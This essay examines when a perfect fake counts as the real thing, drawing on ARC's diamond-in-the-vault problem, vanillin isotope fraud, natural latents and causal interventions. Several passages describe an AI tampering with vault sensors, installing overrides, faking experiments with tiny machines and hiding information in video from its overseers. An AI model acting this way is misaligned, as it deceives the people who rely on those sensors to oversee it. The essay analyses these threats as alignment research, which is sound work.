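Every description in the training data belonged to a real sensor. If the model gets a description of a sensor and can infer that the sensor doesn't exist, the reasonable conclusion from its training may be that somebody entered a false description. To give the answer people want, the model would have to reason about a world in which the sensor existed, which its training never required.

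It's also unclear what a test that nobody ran would have shown. Suppose the vault's AI hunts for sensors and tampers with any that it finds. If somebody had put a camera in the north corner, the AI would have found it and made it show a diamond, so "a diamond" may be the correct answer to what that camera would have shown. A faker who responds to tests can change the result of each one as it comes up, though we tend to think of the feasible tests as a fixed list that the counterfeit either passes or fails. At the extreme, Christiano imagines tiny machines that could fake the result of almost any experiment.

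He has a more practical worry about experiments that people carry out afterwards. Someone who suspects the vault is empty could ask a second AI to design an experiment to prove it, such as building an X-ray machine. But the instruments that record the result may also be compromised, or the experiment may be a form of tampering. An AI that can make a full vault look empty can produce alarming evidence whether or not anything is wrong, so the evidence is worthless.

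One way round this is to look at how many steps it takes to produce the alarming evidence. If someone has already tampered with the vault, a few steps may be enough to undo the tampering and reveal what it hid, whereas in an untouched vault the AI would have to do all the tampering first. A short route to an alarming result would therefore be a sign of tampering.

Christiano answers with some arithmetic. Suppose that tampering which takes 10N + 100 steps can be undone in N steps:

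| Steps spent tampering | Steps needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| 200 | 10 |
| 1,100 | 100 |
| 2,100 | 200 |

The 200-step job is easy to catch, because it can be revealed in 10 steps and no tampering from scratch is that quick. Christiano uses the 1,100-step job as his example of a vault that looks cleaner than an untouched one. The formula makes the two about even, since undoing that job takes about 100 steps and tampering from scratch takes at least 100. A 2,100-step job clearly does make the vault look cleaner, because undoing it takes 200 steps and someone could make an innocent vault look suspicious in fewer. On this measure, a tamperer can make the worst vault look the safest just by working longer.

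The numbers are made up, and real tampering may not follow such a formula. If undoing the work always took fewer than 100 steps, however long the tampering had lasted, the method would succeed. The example shows that we need some reason to think it would always take so few.

Having a great many sensors gives some reason for optimism. An Alignment Research Center essay points out that it would be "kind of insane" to imagine a human rebellion today that succeeded and left no trace. The owner also needn't work out exactly what happened, and can stop if the records show anything odd that could have been avoided. But the essay also says that if a sensor reading is whatever ends up in a dataset in a data centre, anyone who takes over the data centre can rewrite all the readings, however many sensors there are. It adds that a world where the most capable systems would tamper if they could, and fail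 only because the defenders are physically stronger, seems unstable.

### The contest over vanillin

Chemists and fraudsters have had a real contest of this kind for decades over vanillin, the molecule mainly responsible for the flavour of vanilla. Vanillin comes from the seed pods of an orchid, but manufacturers can also make it from petroleum chemicals or from lignin, a by-product of wood pulping. The synthetic version is the same molecule and tastes the same. Chen, Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *Authentic Aroma and Compound-Specific Isotope Ratios (δ13C, δ2H) Profiles of Vanilla Pods*, put the price of synthetic vanillin at 10 to 20 dollars a kilogram, against 1,250 to 4,400 dollars for natural vanilla.

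Fraudsters can therefore use real vanillin and fake only its origin. "Natural vanillin" is a provenance concept, one that applies partly because of a thing's history.

In the cheapest test, chemists separate the contents of the bottle and check for the many compounds besides vanillin that vanilla pods contain. But as Le, Martineau and colleagues (2022) note in *Site-specific carbon isotope measurements of vanillin reference materials by nuclear magnetic resonance*, this doesn't catch a counterfeiter who adds the other flavouring substances found in vanilla.

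A better idea is to test the vanillin molecule itself, using the isotopes of carbon, which behave almost identically in chemical reactions but differ in mass. Living plants take in a little radioactive carbon-14 from the air. It decays with a half-life of 5,730 years, so petroleum has practically none left. Natural vanillin is therefore very slightly radioactive, unlike vanillin made from petroleum. According to *Cosi simili, cosi diverse 3. Plain Vanilla*, an essay on the chemist Roald Hoffmann's website, forgers began to mix in small amounts of synthetic vanillin labelled with carbon-14 once companies started to receive warnings.

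Analysts also measured carbon-13, which is stable. They express the result as a difference from a standard, in parts per thousand:

δ¹³C = (R of the sample / R of the standard − 1) × 1,000

where R is the ratio of carbon-13 to carbon-12. The vanilla orchid has an unusual form of photosynthesis that leaves it with more carbon-13 than most plants. Chen and colleagues give these ranges:

| Source of the vanillin | δ¹³C, parts per thousand |
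|---|---|
| Vanilla pods | −22.0 to −15.5 |
| Petroleum and lignin | −36.2 to −24.9 |
| Glucose | about −12.5 |

The pods don't overlap with petroleum and lignin, so this was a good test until the counterfeiters added carbon-13 as well. According to Molecule of the Month's *Vanillin* (2008), they usually added it at just one site in the molecule. *Plain Vanilla* identifies that site as a methyl group, the cheapest place to put it.

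This shortcut left a trace that we can estimate. Vanillin has eight carbon atoms, and the value for the whole molecule is their average. To raise that average from −30 to −20 parts per thousand by enriching one atom, a counterfeiter has to raise that atom by 80. Le and colleagues give about 50 as the range of carbon-13 variation in natural compounds, so the enriched atom is abnormal even though the molecule's average is ordinary.

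Nuclear magnetic resonance can find that atom. Each of vanillin's eight carbon positions produces a separate peak, and the area of the peak shows how much carbon-13 is there. If carbon-13 were spread evenly, every position would have 12.5% of the total. In the fake just described, the enriched position has about 13.4% and each of the others about 12.4%. Natural differences are smaller, and detecting them requires a precision of a few parts per thousand. Le and colleagues used about 250 milligrams of vanillin for each sample and recorded five spectra, each taking 140 minutes.

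The pattern is informative because it depends on how the molecule was made. Reactions run at slightly different speeds when a heavier isotope replaces a lighter one, as the review *From Waste to Value* explains, so each route to vanillin leaves its own distribution. An average across the molecule can miss these differences. For example, *Site-specific hydrogen isotope measurements of vanillin by 2H-qNMR and GC-IRMS* reports that ethanol from corn and from agave have similar overall carbon isotope ratios, but that the ratios at their two carbon positions differ significantly.

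Chemists had earlier used the same approach on hydrogen. In *Detection of sophisticated adulterations of natural vanilla flavors and extracts*, Remaud, Martin and colleagues (1997) improved the precision of the hydrogen measurements and enlarged a database of vanillin from beans grown in different countries. The hydrogen method needs about a gram of vanillin and five hours. Le and colleagues say that it can detect natural vanillin diluted with around 10% synthetic vanillin, but that it can't separate some vanillins that producers make with microbes.

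Those microbial products have made the average easier to fake. *Isotopic characterization of vanillin ex glucose by GC-IRMS* (2019) describes vanillin made from glucose, which has more carbon-13 than vanillin from pods. Instead of buying expensive isotopes, a fraudster can now mix 57% glucose vanillin, at −12.5, with 43% synthetic vanillin, at −30, and get −20, in the middle of the natural range. In *Application of 13C Quantitative NMR Spectroscopy to Isotopic Analyses for Vanillin Authentication*, Pironti, Ricciardi and colleagues (2021) warn that fraudsters can easily manipulate the overall value by mixing cheap sources.

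Chen and colleagues suggest measuring hydrogen too. A fraudster mixing two ingredients can adjust only their proportion, so setting it to match the carbon value also fixes the hydrogen value. Matching both generally takes a third ingredient, and matching eight separate carbon positions takes many more. Real vanilla varies, however, which gives the fraudster some room. In the ten pod extracts that Chen and colleagues measured, the hydrogen value ranged from −99 to −63. Knowing the species helps, since *Vanilla planifolia* had carbon values between −20.5 and −19.1 and *Vanilla tahitensis* about −16.5, but ten extracts are a small sample.

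Even a perfect match at every position would leave further tests to run. Stein, Lloyd and Stolper (2022) measure how often two rare isotopes occur together in the same methyl group in *Clumped methyl isotopes to trace origins of flavors and laboratory standards*. A forger could get the right amounts of carbon-13 and heavy hydrogen but still pair them too often or too rarely. As with the Fermat test, passing every test of single positions doesn't guarantee passing a test of pairs.

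According to *Plain Vanilla*, a forger could beat the position-by-position test only by building the molecule the way nature does. That would be a scientific achievement, but it would also be very expensive, and the point of the fraud is to sell something cheap at a high price. The contest between forgers and testers therefore tends to end when either the fake or the test becomes too expensive.

Suppose "natural" meant only passing the tests in use. Then a photograph of a diamond would be a diamond until someone installed a scale. Likewise, a bottle of enriched vanillin would have been natural until laboratories began to measure isotopes at single positions in the molecule. It would then have become synthetic, even though its contents hadn't changed.

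The history is harder to interpret for tests that anyone could feasibly run. Fakes that passed the best test of their day have repeatedly failed a later one, which is some reason to doubt any claim that a particular bottle passes every feasible test. But we know only about the fakes that chemists caught. If some got past every test, the statistics count them as natural vanilla. Vanillin fraudsters also have to make a profit, so they stop well short of the best fake that money could buy, while a thief who wanted the diamond badly enough might go further.

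### A thief who has the real diamond

Wentworth's hardest case is the thief who has the real diamond to copy from. The thief could put it in front of another set of instruments and feed their output to the owner's screens, so that any flaw in the stone shows up where it should. In symbols:

P[Obs | do(plan that lets the theft happen)] = P[Obs | do(plan that prevents it)]

If the thief also fools the held-out sensors, cross-checking them is useless. When the two plans are equally likely beforehand, all the readings still leave a full bit of uncertainty about whether the diamond is gone. Someone who knows which plan the machinery followed and understands what that plan does has no uncertainty about it.

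Wentworth has no method for getting the answer out of the plan, though he expects that one is possible in principle. The predictor may never compute whether the diamond is gone, because it can forecast the readings without doing so. Looking inside the predictor for the answer may therefore not be enough. Somebody might have to extract its whole model of how the world works and use that to calculate what happens to the diamond.

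One reader objected that the readings aren't identical over the whole episode. They match once the thief's equipment is running, but something in the earlier readings must have led the predictor to expect a thief. On this view, the evidence was there, but people don't know which signs to look for.

People might also judge a plan by looking at similar plans. A plan that tampers invisibly may resemble one that tampers clumsily, say by putting an impossible picture on the screen, and the clumsy version would reveal the tampering. Christiano replies that some plans may have no similar plan that tampers visibly. He imagines an AI that begins by installing a device that cuts the AI's power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Changing action 34,279 to make the tampering visible would only trip the device, so no tampering would happen.

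The case shows that matching every instrument's reading isn't enough to make the diamond present. But it doesn't refute the identity claim if "every channel" is interpreted as broadly as possible, because the channels then include the plan and every other physical trace of the theft.

Wentworth describes two situations in which the owner is even worse off. In one, the thief has a copy of the system meant to detect the theft. The thief can run it, see whether it predicts that the diamond will be stolen, and do the opposite. In the other, the thief put up the screens before the owner's first observation, so the owner has no genuine reading for comparison. Wentworth thinks nobody could solve this second case even in principle. The owner can't tell the screens from a diamond, but someone standing in the vault could see the backs of the screens and the empty pedestal.

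## Is the concept the cause of the evidence or a summary of it?

A thief who hangs screens in front of a vault's cameras changes every picture of the diamond without changing what is on the pedestal. But if someone paints every patch of a blue bike green, the bike is now green, and anyone who says it only looks green on every patch misunderstands what a green bike is.

The identity claim holds for the bike but not for the vault. The patches of paint are parts of the bike's surface, and "green" summarises their colour, so changing the colour of every patch changes the colour of the bike. The pictures are effects of the diamond, if there is one, so changing all of them needn't change what is in the vault. A perfect fake is therefore the real thing if the concept summarises the evidence, but not necessarily if it refers to the cause of the evidence.

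### Parts and effects

The natural latents that Wentworth and Lorell use as examples include both summaries and causes. The channels for the temperature of a gas are chunks of the gas itself, so anyone who heats every chunk has heated the gas. The channels for the bias of a coin are flips, which are effects of the bias. A trickster who catches each flip and turns it heads up has forced every result, but a fair coin is still fair afterwards. (The patches in Wentworth and Lorell's picture of a bike are also effects, unlike patches of the actual paint.)

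A concept can have both kinds of channel. A room's temperature causes the readings on its wall thermometers, so holding a lighter under each thermometer raises every reading but barely warms the room. The air in each corner is part of what the room's temperature describes, so heating all of that air does warm the room.

In Wentworth and Lorell's experiment with 1,000 flips of a coin, the coin's bias is a cause of the flips and the majority result is a summary of them. By the theorem about mediators, someone who knew the bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty left about the majority. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, the majority also matches the side that the coin favours about 98.7% of the time. A person who learned the phrase "a heads coin" by watching ordinary flips might not find out for years whether it meant a coin that favours heads or one that has mostly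 landed heads. The trickster separates the two meanings by making the coin land mostly heads without changing its bias.

Parts can have a common cause too. Every patch of a new bike is blue because the factory sprayed it blue. On bikes never repainted, any patch reveals both the bike's current colour and the colour the factory chose. These are relabellings of each other, so either is a natural latent over the patches if the other is. After the green repaint, the bike's colour is green and the factory's choice is still blue. Someone buying a green bike cares about its current colour, while a collector may care about the factory's choice. The conditions for a natural latent don't determine whether a word refers to the current colour or the factory's choice.

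### Observing a reading and setting it

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose diagrams Wentworth and Lorell borrow, defined precisely what it means to set a variable from outside. In a causal model, each variable has a mechanism, a rule that produces its value from its direct causes and perhaps some chance. An intervention on X, written do(X = x), replaces the mechanism for X with the constant x and leaves every other mechanism unchanged.

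For ten flips of a coin with bias L, the model is

P[L, X₁, …, X₁₀] = P[L] · P[X₁ | L] · … · P[X₁₀ | L]

If we observe ten heads, we learn about the coin's bias, L. If every bias was equally likely at first, the chance of heads on the next flip rises from 1/2 to 11/12. If the trickster sets all ten flips to heads, we delete the ten factors P[Xᵢ | L] and only P[L] remains, so the chance of heads on the next free flip is still 1/2.

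For the bike, the rule runs the other way, with the overall colour L as a function of the patches:

L = f(X₁, …, Xₙ)

Setting every patch to green deletes whatever made the patches blue but leaves this rule in place, so L becomes green. The patches don't cause the bike to be green the way a spark causes a fire, since they make up the thing that is green. This doesn't matter here, because L still changes when someone sets the patches.

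Probabilities alone can't show which way the rule runs. For one latent and one channel, Bayes' rule gives

P[L] · P[X | L] = P[X] · P[L | X]

The left side describes picking the latent first and then the reading, and the right side describes the reverse, but the two products are always equal. Wentworth and Lorell take the joint distribution as given and use their arrows only to state how it factorises. Their conditions therefore contain no information about what would happen if somebody interfered with a channel.

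This lets us test the counterfeit argument's claim that being a diamond is nothing more than what the channels share. We imagine setting all the channels directly and ask whether that would put a diamond on the pedestal. It wouldn't if the channels were a camera, a scale and a heat probe. But if they were chips that together made up the whole stone, turning every chip of a glass stone into carbon in the right lattice would make it a diamond.

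The success with chips doesn't help the owner much, though, because she learns about a chip by looking at it, scratching it or putting it in a machine, and the results are effects of the chip. The identity claim holds for the actual state of the parts, but not for an instrument's readings of that state.

### Status, extraversion and other things people measure indirectly

Psychologists and sociologists have long argued about the same distinction. They call a construct reflective if it causes its indicators, and formative if its indicators define or produce it. Borsboom (2006), citing earlier work by Bollen and Lennox, says that formative models treat the observations as determining the construct.

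The standard example of a formative concept is socioeconomic status. *Formative and Reflective Models* gives its four indicators as education, occupational prestige, income and neighbourhood. Someone who earns a degree, gets a better job and moves to a richer area has raised her socioeconomic status. It would be strange to say that she only looks higher-status and that her real status hasn't changed. But someone who lies about his income in a survey hasn't raised his status, because income is part of status and the survey answer is only an effect of income.

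So a defender of the identity claim seems to need a formative construct, but a formative construct usually isn't a natural latent. Suppose education and income are each either high or low, independently and with equal chances, and status is the number of "highs". Knowing only someone's education leaves a full bit of uncertainty about her status, so redundancy fails. If we know that her status is 1, learning that her education is high tells us that her income is low, so mediation also fails. People who meet every indicator do have high status, but no single indicator is enough to establish it. The bike's colour avoids this problem only because someone painted all the patches the same colour, so they agree with one another.

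Reflective indicators are much better suited to redundancy than formative ones. Several thermometers in one room agree because the room's temperature causes all their readings, and we can remove one without changing what the others measure. If we remove income from an index of socioeconomic status, we have arguably changed what the index is about. But somebody can also manipulate reflective indicators directly without changing the construct they are meant to measure.

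Researchers can't always tell from their data which kind of construct they have. *Formative and Reflective Models* concludes that Rasch analysis, a statistical method that places people and test questions on a single scale, can't distinguish a construct that causes its indicators from one that is a composite of them, because the method uses only associations. Researchers could learn more by changing one indicator and observing what happens.

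Borsboom uses the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion, to show the problem with confusing the two. Researchers often compute scores for these traits by principal component analysis, which produces weighted sums of people's questionnaire answers. They may then explain the answers by the traits. But a weighted sum of answers can't cause the answers, any more than a total exam mark can cause the marks for each question. If extraversion causes anything, it must be something other than the component score.

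A shy applicant who gives an extravert's answer to every question therefore really has an extravert's component score but only appears to have the trait. People could argue indefinitely about whether she "is an extravert" if one side meant the score and the other meant the trait.

*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) argues that latent variable models make consistent sense only if the latent variable is real. The paper allows that the variable may cause its indicators, but a model of differences between people doesn't, by itself, support causal conclusions about any one person. For those, the researcher has to model the processes within the individual. Similarly, in the vault, we can learn from readings of a thousand ordinary stones how diamonds differ from glass, but not what one camera will show after a thief has reached its wiring.

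Whether a formative index measures anything is controversial. On a strict view of measurement, an instrument measures an attribute only if the attribute causes the reading. On this view, a thermometer measures temperature, but an index of socioeconomic status only adds up some facts. *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators: A Minority Report* (Bollen and Diamantopoulos, 2017) takes the other side. It describes a backlash against such indicators, which go against the predominant view that indicators depend on latent variables.

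One objection is that the meaning of a formative construct shifts from study to study. Researchers may choose the weights for education and income by how well the index predicts some outcome. An index built to predict health might give most weight to income, and one built to predict reading habits might give most weight to education, though both would have the same name. Bollen (2007) replies that the problem comes mainly from a model that has the wrong structure and is also underidentified, which means the observed variables can't determine all its unknowns. The wrong structure then goes unnoticed. He says a correctly specified model avoids the problem, whichever type of indicator it uses.

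Defenders of formative measurement also distinguish a composite, which is an exact combination of its indicators, from a latent variable that its indicators only help to cause. If status is a weighted sum of education, job, income and neighbourhood, two people who match on all four must have the same status. If those four things help to cause status but family connections also affect it, two people could match on all four and still differ in status. So the claim that a counterfeit matching every indicator is the real thing requires the concept to be an exact composite, and it isn't enough for the indicators to help cause it.

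Some constructs may fit neither model. *Constructed Measures and Causal Inference* argues that data on psychological and social constructs will often violate the implications of both. A questionnaire on wellbeing, for instance, might ask about sleep and mood, which affect each other. For a concept like that, we would have to ask what changing each indicator does, and the effects might differ.

### Three positive sensors and an override

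A diamond is a cause of its readings, so the owner has to allow for other causes. Suppose the vault is equally likely to contain a diamond or nothing. It has three sensors, each right 99% of the time in either case, with independent errors. If all three are positive, each multiplies the odds of a diamond by 0.99/0.01, or 99:

99 × 99 × 99 = 970,299

The odds are 970,299 to 1 that the diamond is there.

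Now add a 0.1% chance of a shared override that forces every sensor to read positive, whether or not there is a diamond. The chance of three positives becomes

with a diamond: 0.999 × 0.99³ + 0.001 ≈ 0.9703

without one: 0.999 × 0.01³ + 0.001 ≈ 0.001001

Dividing one by the other gives odds of about 969 to 1. The one-in-a-thousand chance of an override makes the evidence about a thousand times weaker, because it accounts for almost all of the chance of three false positives.

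More sensors of the same kind won't fix this. Even if they had no errors of their own, the chance that they all read positive without a diamond would be at least 0.001, and the chance with a diamond can't exceed 1. The odds therefore never rise above 1,000 to 1.

In fact, unanimous agreement among more of these imperfect sensors is worse evidence. Four positives out of four give odds of about 961 to 1, and a hundred out of a hundred give about 367 to 1. If there really were a diamond and no override, at least one of a hundred sensors would probably have made a mistake. Three positives and one negative give 9,801 to 1, about ten times the odds from four positives, because the negative proves that the override is off. (A careful thief could spoil this by programming in an occasional negative.)

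The owner gains much more from a sensor that the override can't reach. If a fourth sensor on separate wiring is also right 99% of the time, a positive reading from it raises the odds from 969:1 to about 96,000:1.

The result depends heavily on how likely the override is:

| Chance of an override | Odds of a diamond after three positives |
|---|---|
| 0 | 970,299 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 969 to 1 |
| 1% | 97 to 1 |
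| 10% | 9.7 to 1 |
| 50% | 2.0 to 1 |

Overrides may be rare among all possible plans but common among the plans that get chosen. Suppose one in 1,000 possible plans installs an override, and a planner samples some plans at random and picks the one most likely to produce three positive readings. A plan that keeps the diamond safe without an override has a 97% chance of producing them, because the sensors sometimes err, while a plan with an override has a 100% chance. The planner will therefore choose a plan with an override whenever its sample includes one.

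After looking through 693 plans, the search is as likely as not to have found an override. If the owner's prior odds on the diamond are still even, three positive readings now give odds of only about 2 to 1. After 5,000 plans, the chance of an override is over 99%, and the readings are almost worthless. The sensors are still as accurate as before when left alone, but the search has changed the cases in which they are used.

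### What the sensors still agree on

The override also changes which latent variable is natural over the sensors. Without it, "a diamond is there" satisfies mediation exactly, because the sensors err independently, but with a 0.1% chance of an override it no longer does. In an empty vault, a given sensor then has a 1.1% chance of reading positive. That chance rises to 10% if one other sensor has read positive, and to 91% if two others have.

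Adding "the override is on" to the latent restores mediation. But no sensor can reveal both whether there is a diamond and whether the override is on, because a positive reading looks the same whichever produced it.

Each sensor nearly determines whether the vault appears to contain a diamond, meaning that either there is one or the override is on. This latent stays approximately natural however common overrides become, but "a diamond is there" does not. When the chance of an override is 0.1%, a single sensor leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about either latent, and we could hardly tell them apart. When the chance is 50%, a sensor leaves about 0.04 bits of uncertainty about the appearance and 0.71 bits about the diamond.

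So redundancy can survive a great deal of tampering, but the channels then carry redundant information about the appearance of a diamond. The formal argument for the identity claim is sound if we read "diamond" as "appears to be a diamond" throughout. On that reading, hanging up a good enough screen produces a diamond, and the owner would have no reason to pay for a stone. If she would object to finding only a screen, she was using "diamond" to mean the cause of the readings.

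### Two nearly matching predictions with very different latents

Changing from one natural latent to another took only about 10 bits of evidence, enough to move from a 0.1% chance of an override to even odds (log₂ 999 ≈ 10). Noticing the edge of a screen in one photograph might provide that much. Wentworth had found a similar but more extreme case in the theory itself, and it limits what natural latents can guarantee.

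The theorem about translating concepts requires two people to make exactly the same predictions. Wentworth (2024), in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, asked what happens if their predictions only nearly match. As a measure of the mismatch, he used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

This is the average evidence for P over Q, in bits, that someone gets from an observation when P is correct.

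Suppose a line carries messages of a million random bits. If the line works, the output matches the input. If it is broken, the output is a million random bits unrelated to the input. Alice is almost sure the line works, and Bob is almost sure it's broken. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion.

If the output matches the input, that is about 50 bits of evidence for Alice's view, because she gave that result about 2⁵⁰ times the probability that Bob did. A mismatch is about 50 bits of evidence for Bob's. The divergence is therefore about 50 bits in either direction, which is small compared with a million-bit message.

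For Alice, the whole message is approximately a natural latent over the input and the output, because she can read it off either end. This goes wrong only if the line is broken, which adds an average error of about

1,000,000 × 2⁻⁵⁰ ≈ 2⁻³⁰ bits

or a billionth of a bit. For Bob, the two ends have nothing in common, so his natural latent is a constant that carries no information, with an error that is just as small. Their latents differ by a million bits. With longer messages and smaller doubts, we can bring both errors as close to zero as we like while the gap between the latents grows. So there is no general rule that people with nearly the same predictions, by this measure, have nearly the same natural latents.

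Wentworth granted that Alice's and Bob's distributions are intuitively very different, and that the divergence may be the wrong measure of closeness. One reader doubted that the result was a defect, since a short scientific paper can rightly overturn someone's whole way of describing a system. The same reader suggested that a better measure would take interventions into account, because people use concepts to control the world as well as to predict it. Such a measure would suit the vault, because two owners who disagree about whether an override is rare or common may expect similar readings but should choose very different plans.

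Nobody seems to have overturned the counterexample, but several later results limit its consequences. A July 2024 addition to *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* builds a latent by randomly redrawing each channel's reading from its distribution given the other channels. For any two distributions, the mismatch between latents built this way is bounded, though the bound loosens as the number of channels grows, and the post calls it mediocre. In the million-bit example, Alice's and Bob's latents would still differ by about a million bits, but the two would agree, to within about 100 bits, on what each value of a latent implied about the messages.

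*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (August 2024) considers a mixture of distributions, such as vaults with and without an override. It proves that if a latent stays approximately natural over the mixture as the proportions change, it is approximately natural over each distribution separately. The theorem applies only to latents whose probability, given the readings, is the same in every distribution.

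The latent "a diamond is there" fails that requirement. After three positive readings, a diamond is almost certain in a vault with no override, but only 50% likely in a vault where the override is on. The latent "most sensors read positive" meets the requirement and is approximately natural in both vaults. So requiring a latent to be robust in this sense gives us a summary of the readings instead of the diamond.

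Two essays from 2026 show how rarely the exact conditions hold. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* considers a fair bit and a copy that has a 1% chance of being replaced by a random bit. The bit and its copy share 0.955 bits of information, but if one person sees only the bit and another sees only the copy, they can't compute any informative quantity that they are certain to agree on. The essay describes this as essentially the tiny-mixtures problem.

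*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* considers two people who each see a separate long run of rolls of the same biased die. However long the runs are, either person would gain about half a bit more information about the bias by also seeing the other's run, because doubling the data halves the variance of the estimate. The bias fully explains why the runs resemble each other, but neither person can learn as much about it from one run as from both.

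Wentworth and Lorell did withdraw a proof, but it was of a different claim. They distinguish deterministic latents, which are functions of the readings, from stochastic ones, which may include information or noise that the readings don't determine. They conjectured that whenever an approximately natural stochastic latent exists, a nearly as good deterministic one also exists. In 2025 they announced a proof, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a fatal flaw in it.

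Lorell published a new proof in August 2026, in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*. It shows that, for two channels with finitely many possible readings, the total error of the best deterministic latent is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Lorell developed the proof with AI models, and it passes verification in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Other contributors soon reduced the factor to 96, and Lorell's tests suggest that the true value is around 2. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, a factor of 1,771 allows the deterministic latent an error of about 1.8 bits, which makes the bound useless for a yes-or-no concept, while a factor of 96 allows only about 0.1 bits.

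The new theorem concerns a single distribution, so it doesn't solve the tiny-mixtures problem, but it helps explain why summaries and causes are so easy to confuse. If an unseen cause is very nearly natural over two channels, some function of the readings, which is a summary of them, is approximately natural over those channels too. By the earlier theorem, the cause then nearly determines the summary, though the summary may leave out details of the cause that the readings don't determine. Someone who only watches the channels may have no reason to ask whether a word refers to the cause or the summary until somebody tampers with the readings.

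## What if the faker changes the cause rather than the evidence?

A faker who puts a screen in front of a camera changes only the picture of the diamond, but a more ambitious one changes the cause of the picture. The result may be another fake or the real thing, depending on which cause the faker changes and what the concept requires of that cause.

### Three causes of the same readings

In a small causal diagram of the vault, arrows run to every reading from each of three possible causes:

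- D, a diamond on the pedestal
- O, an override in the wiring
- S, a substitute object with a diamond's look, weight and conductivity

In Pearl's notation, someone who wants positive readings can choose do(D = 1), do(O = 1) or do(S = 1).

Setting D puts a real diamond there, whether a thief returns the stone or a chemist grows a new one. The identity claim is true in both cases, but only trivially, because nobody has faked anything.

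Setting O makes every reading positive without a diamond, so it is a counterexample to the identity claim. In the extreme case, which ARC calls a "delusion box", no sequence of actions would repair the sensors. The same readings might still be useful to the faker, because an AI could hide the information it needs in some bits of a harmless-looking video. The owner would see a diamond, but the AI could work out from the video that the pedestal is empty.

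The substitute is the disputed case. Let F be true whenever the object on the pedestal has the effects of a diamond, so that F = D or S. The substitute is a diamond if "diamond" means F, but if it means D, the substitute is a fake however well it performs. So only substitution can give the identity claim any real support, and only for concepts defined by their effects, as F is.

A pocket scale brought from home would expose an override of the first scale's reading, provided the override can't reach the pocket scale too. But a substitute that weighs the same as the diamond would pass on both scales, because it is placed on them in the diamond's place.

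### The egg and the tiny machines

One of ARC's examples combines the two. An AI has secretly built an army of tiny machines, which take apart the objects in a room and replace them with versions that look the same from outside. If someone breaks an egg, the machines simulate the sound of cracking and quickly create a yolk. They take the egg's place, like a substitute, but produce each result separately and on request, like an override. ARC uses the case to argue that no possible sensor would reveal some kinds of tampering. The example matters for the vault only if the owner could watch the AI build such an army and notice nothing suspicious, and ARC asks anyone proposing a safe design to show that this can't happen.

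The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a simpler device of this sort, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes. A dead wire is attached to an "electro-fink", which detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live before contact. The wire is dead now, but it would conduct if touched. Martin used the example against the view that a live wire is simply one that would conduct if touched.

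The fake egg is a counterexample to the similar view that an egg is anything that would crack, smell and spill like one. The fake would do all three, but it has no yolk inside until somebody cracks it.

In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis tried to repair the account of dispositions by adding an inner cause. Roughly, an object is disposed to respond in some way if it has an intrinsic property that, together with the test, would cause the response if the object kept the property long enough. The dead wire has no such property until the electro-fink gives it one. An empty shell also lacks one if the machines are outside it, but if they are inside, they are part of the object, which then has an intrinsic property that produces a yolk when someone cracks the shell.

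To answer a similar problem, Lewis imagined a person who hates styrofoam and tears up any styrofoam dish that makes its distinctive sound when struck. The dish would break if struck, but not by the direct and standard process we expect of fragile things. A yolk that machines assemble after the crack doesn't arrive by the standard process either. Choi and Gundersen defend the simple view instead, and would say that the wire really is live while the electro-fink is attached. But even if they are right about wires, the same reasoning would show only that the egg is disposed to produce a yolk, not that it already contains one.

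At what point would the machines have made an egg? It helps to look at what is in the shell before anyone cracks it:

| What the machines do | In the shell before the crack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Play a cracking sound and project a picture of a yolk | Machines | No yolk, no egg |
| Build a yolk as the shell breaks | Machines and ingredients | A real yolk, but no egg beforehand |
| Build the white and yolk early and hold them in place | An egg's contents, propped up by machines | Borderline |
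| Build the whole egg and leave | Whatever a hen's egg contains | An egg in everything but origin |

The important change comes when the yolk is there even if no one tests for it. Before that, the machines only produce the results that tests on an egg would give. Once the machines can be removed without changing the egg, the only remaining reason to call it a fake is that no hen laid it.

Continuing to build yolks only on demand would be difficult. The yolk of a large egg weighs about 17 grams, so the shell would be too light unless the machines stored something of that weight inside. A bright lamp behind the shell shows the yolk's shadow, so the stored material needs roughly the right shape. If you spin a raw egg, stop it with a finger and let go, it starts to turn again because the liquid inside never stopped, so some of the material must be liquid. Each test that could come without warning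 forces the machines to have more of the egg ready. They can avoid this only if they can always predict which test is coming and prepare for it in time.

A sequence of tests is harder still to fake. Ten minutes of boiling changes how an egg spins, feels and tastes, and in a real egg one physical change causes all three differences. The machines have to record the boiling and adjust every later result to match. They could store a separate script for each possible sequence of tests, or they could keep a running model of what a real egg would be like after the tests so far. Either way, someone who cut the machines' power before cracking the egg would find no yolk, because scripts and models don't contain one.

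### Hearts, wings and other functional concepts

A different cause with the right effects isn't enough to make an egg, but it is enough when the concept is functional, meaning that it applies to a thing because of what it does. If "heart" means whatever pumps blood around a body, then an artificial heart made of metal and plastic is a heart, not an imitation.

Biologists use such concepts freely. In an essay carried by YFile (2023), York University's news site, Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch, philosophers who study animal minds, note that bats and birds evolved their wings separately and that vision may have evolved at least 40 times. Biologists regard all the lineages that evolved eyes as having real ones, not good copies.

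Fragility is a functional concept too. Lewis points out that different fragile things may break because of different inner properties, which he calls causal bases. He imagines a glass that swaps one basis for another the instant somebody strikes it. The glass is fragile before and after the swap, and it breaks. Some philosophers conclude that fragility is a second-order property, the property of having some suitable basis or other. F in the vault diagram has the same form, since it requires only that something on the pedestal has the right effects.

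When a concept is defined by a thing's internal makeup, the faker can't substitute a different cause and still produce the real thing. If a diamond has to be carbon in a certain lattice, another material isn't diamond, even if it affects every instrument in the vault the same way.

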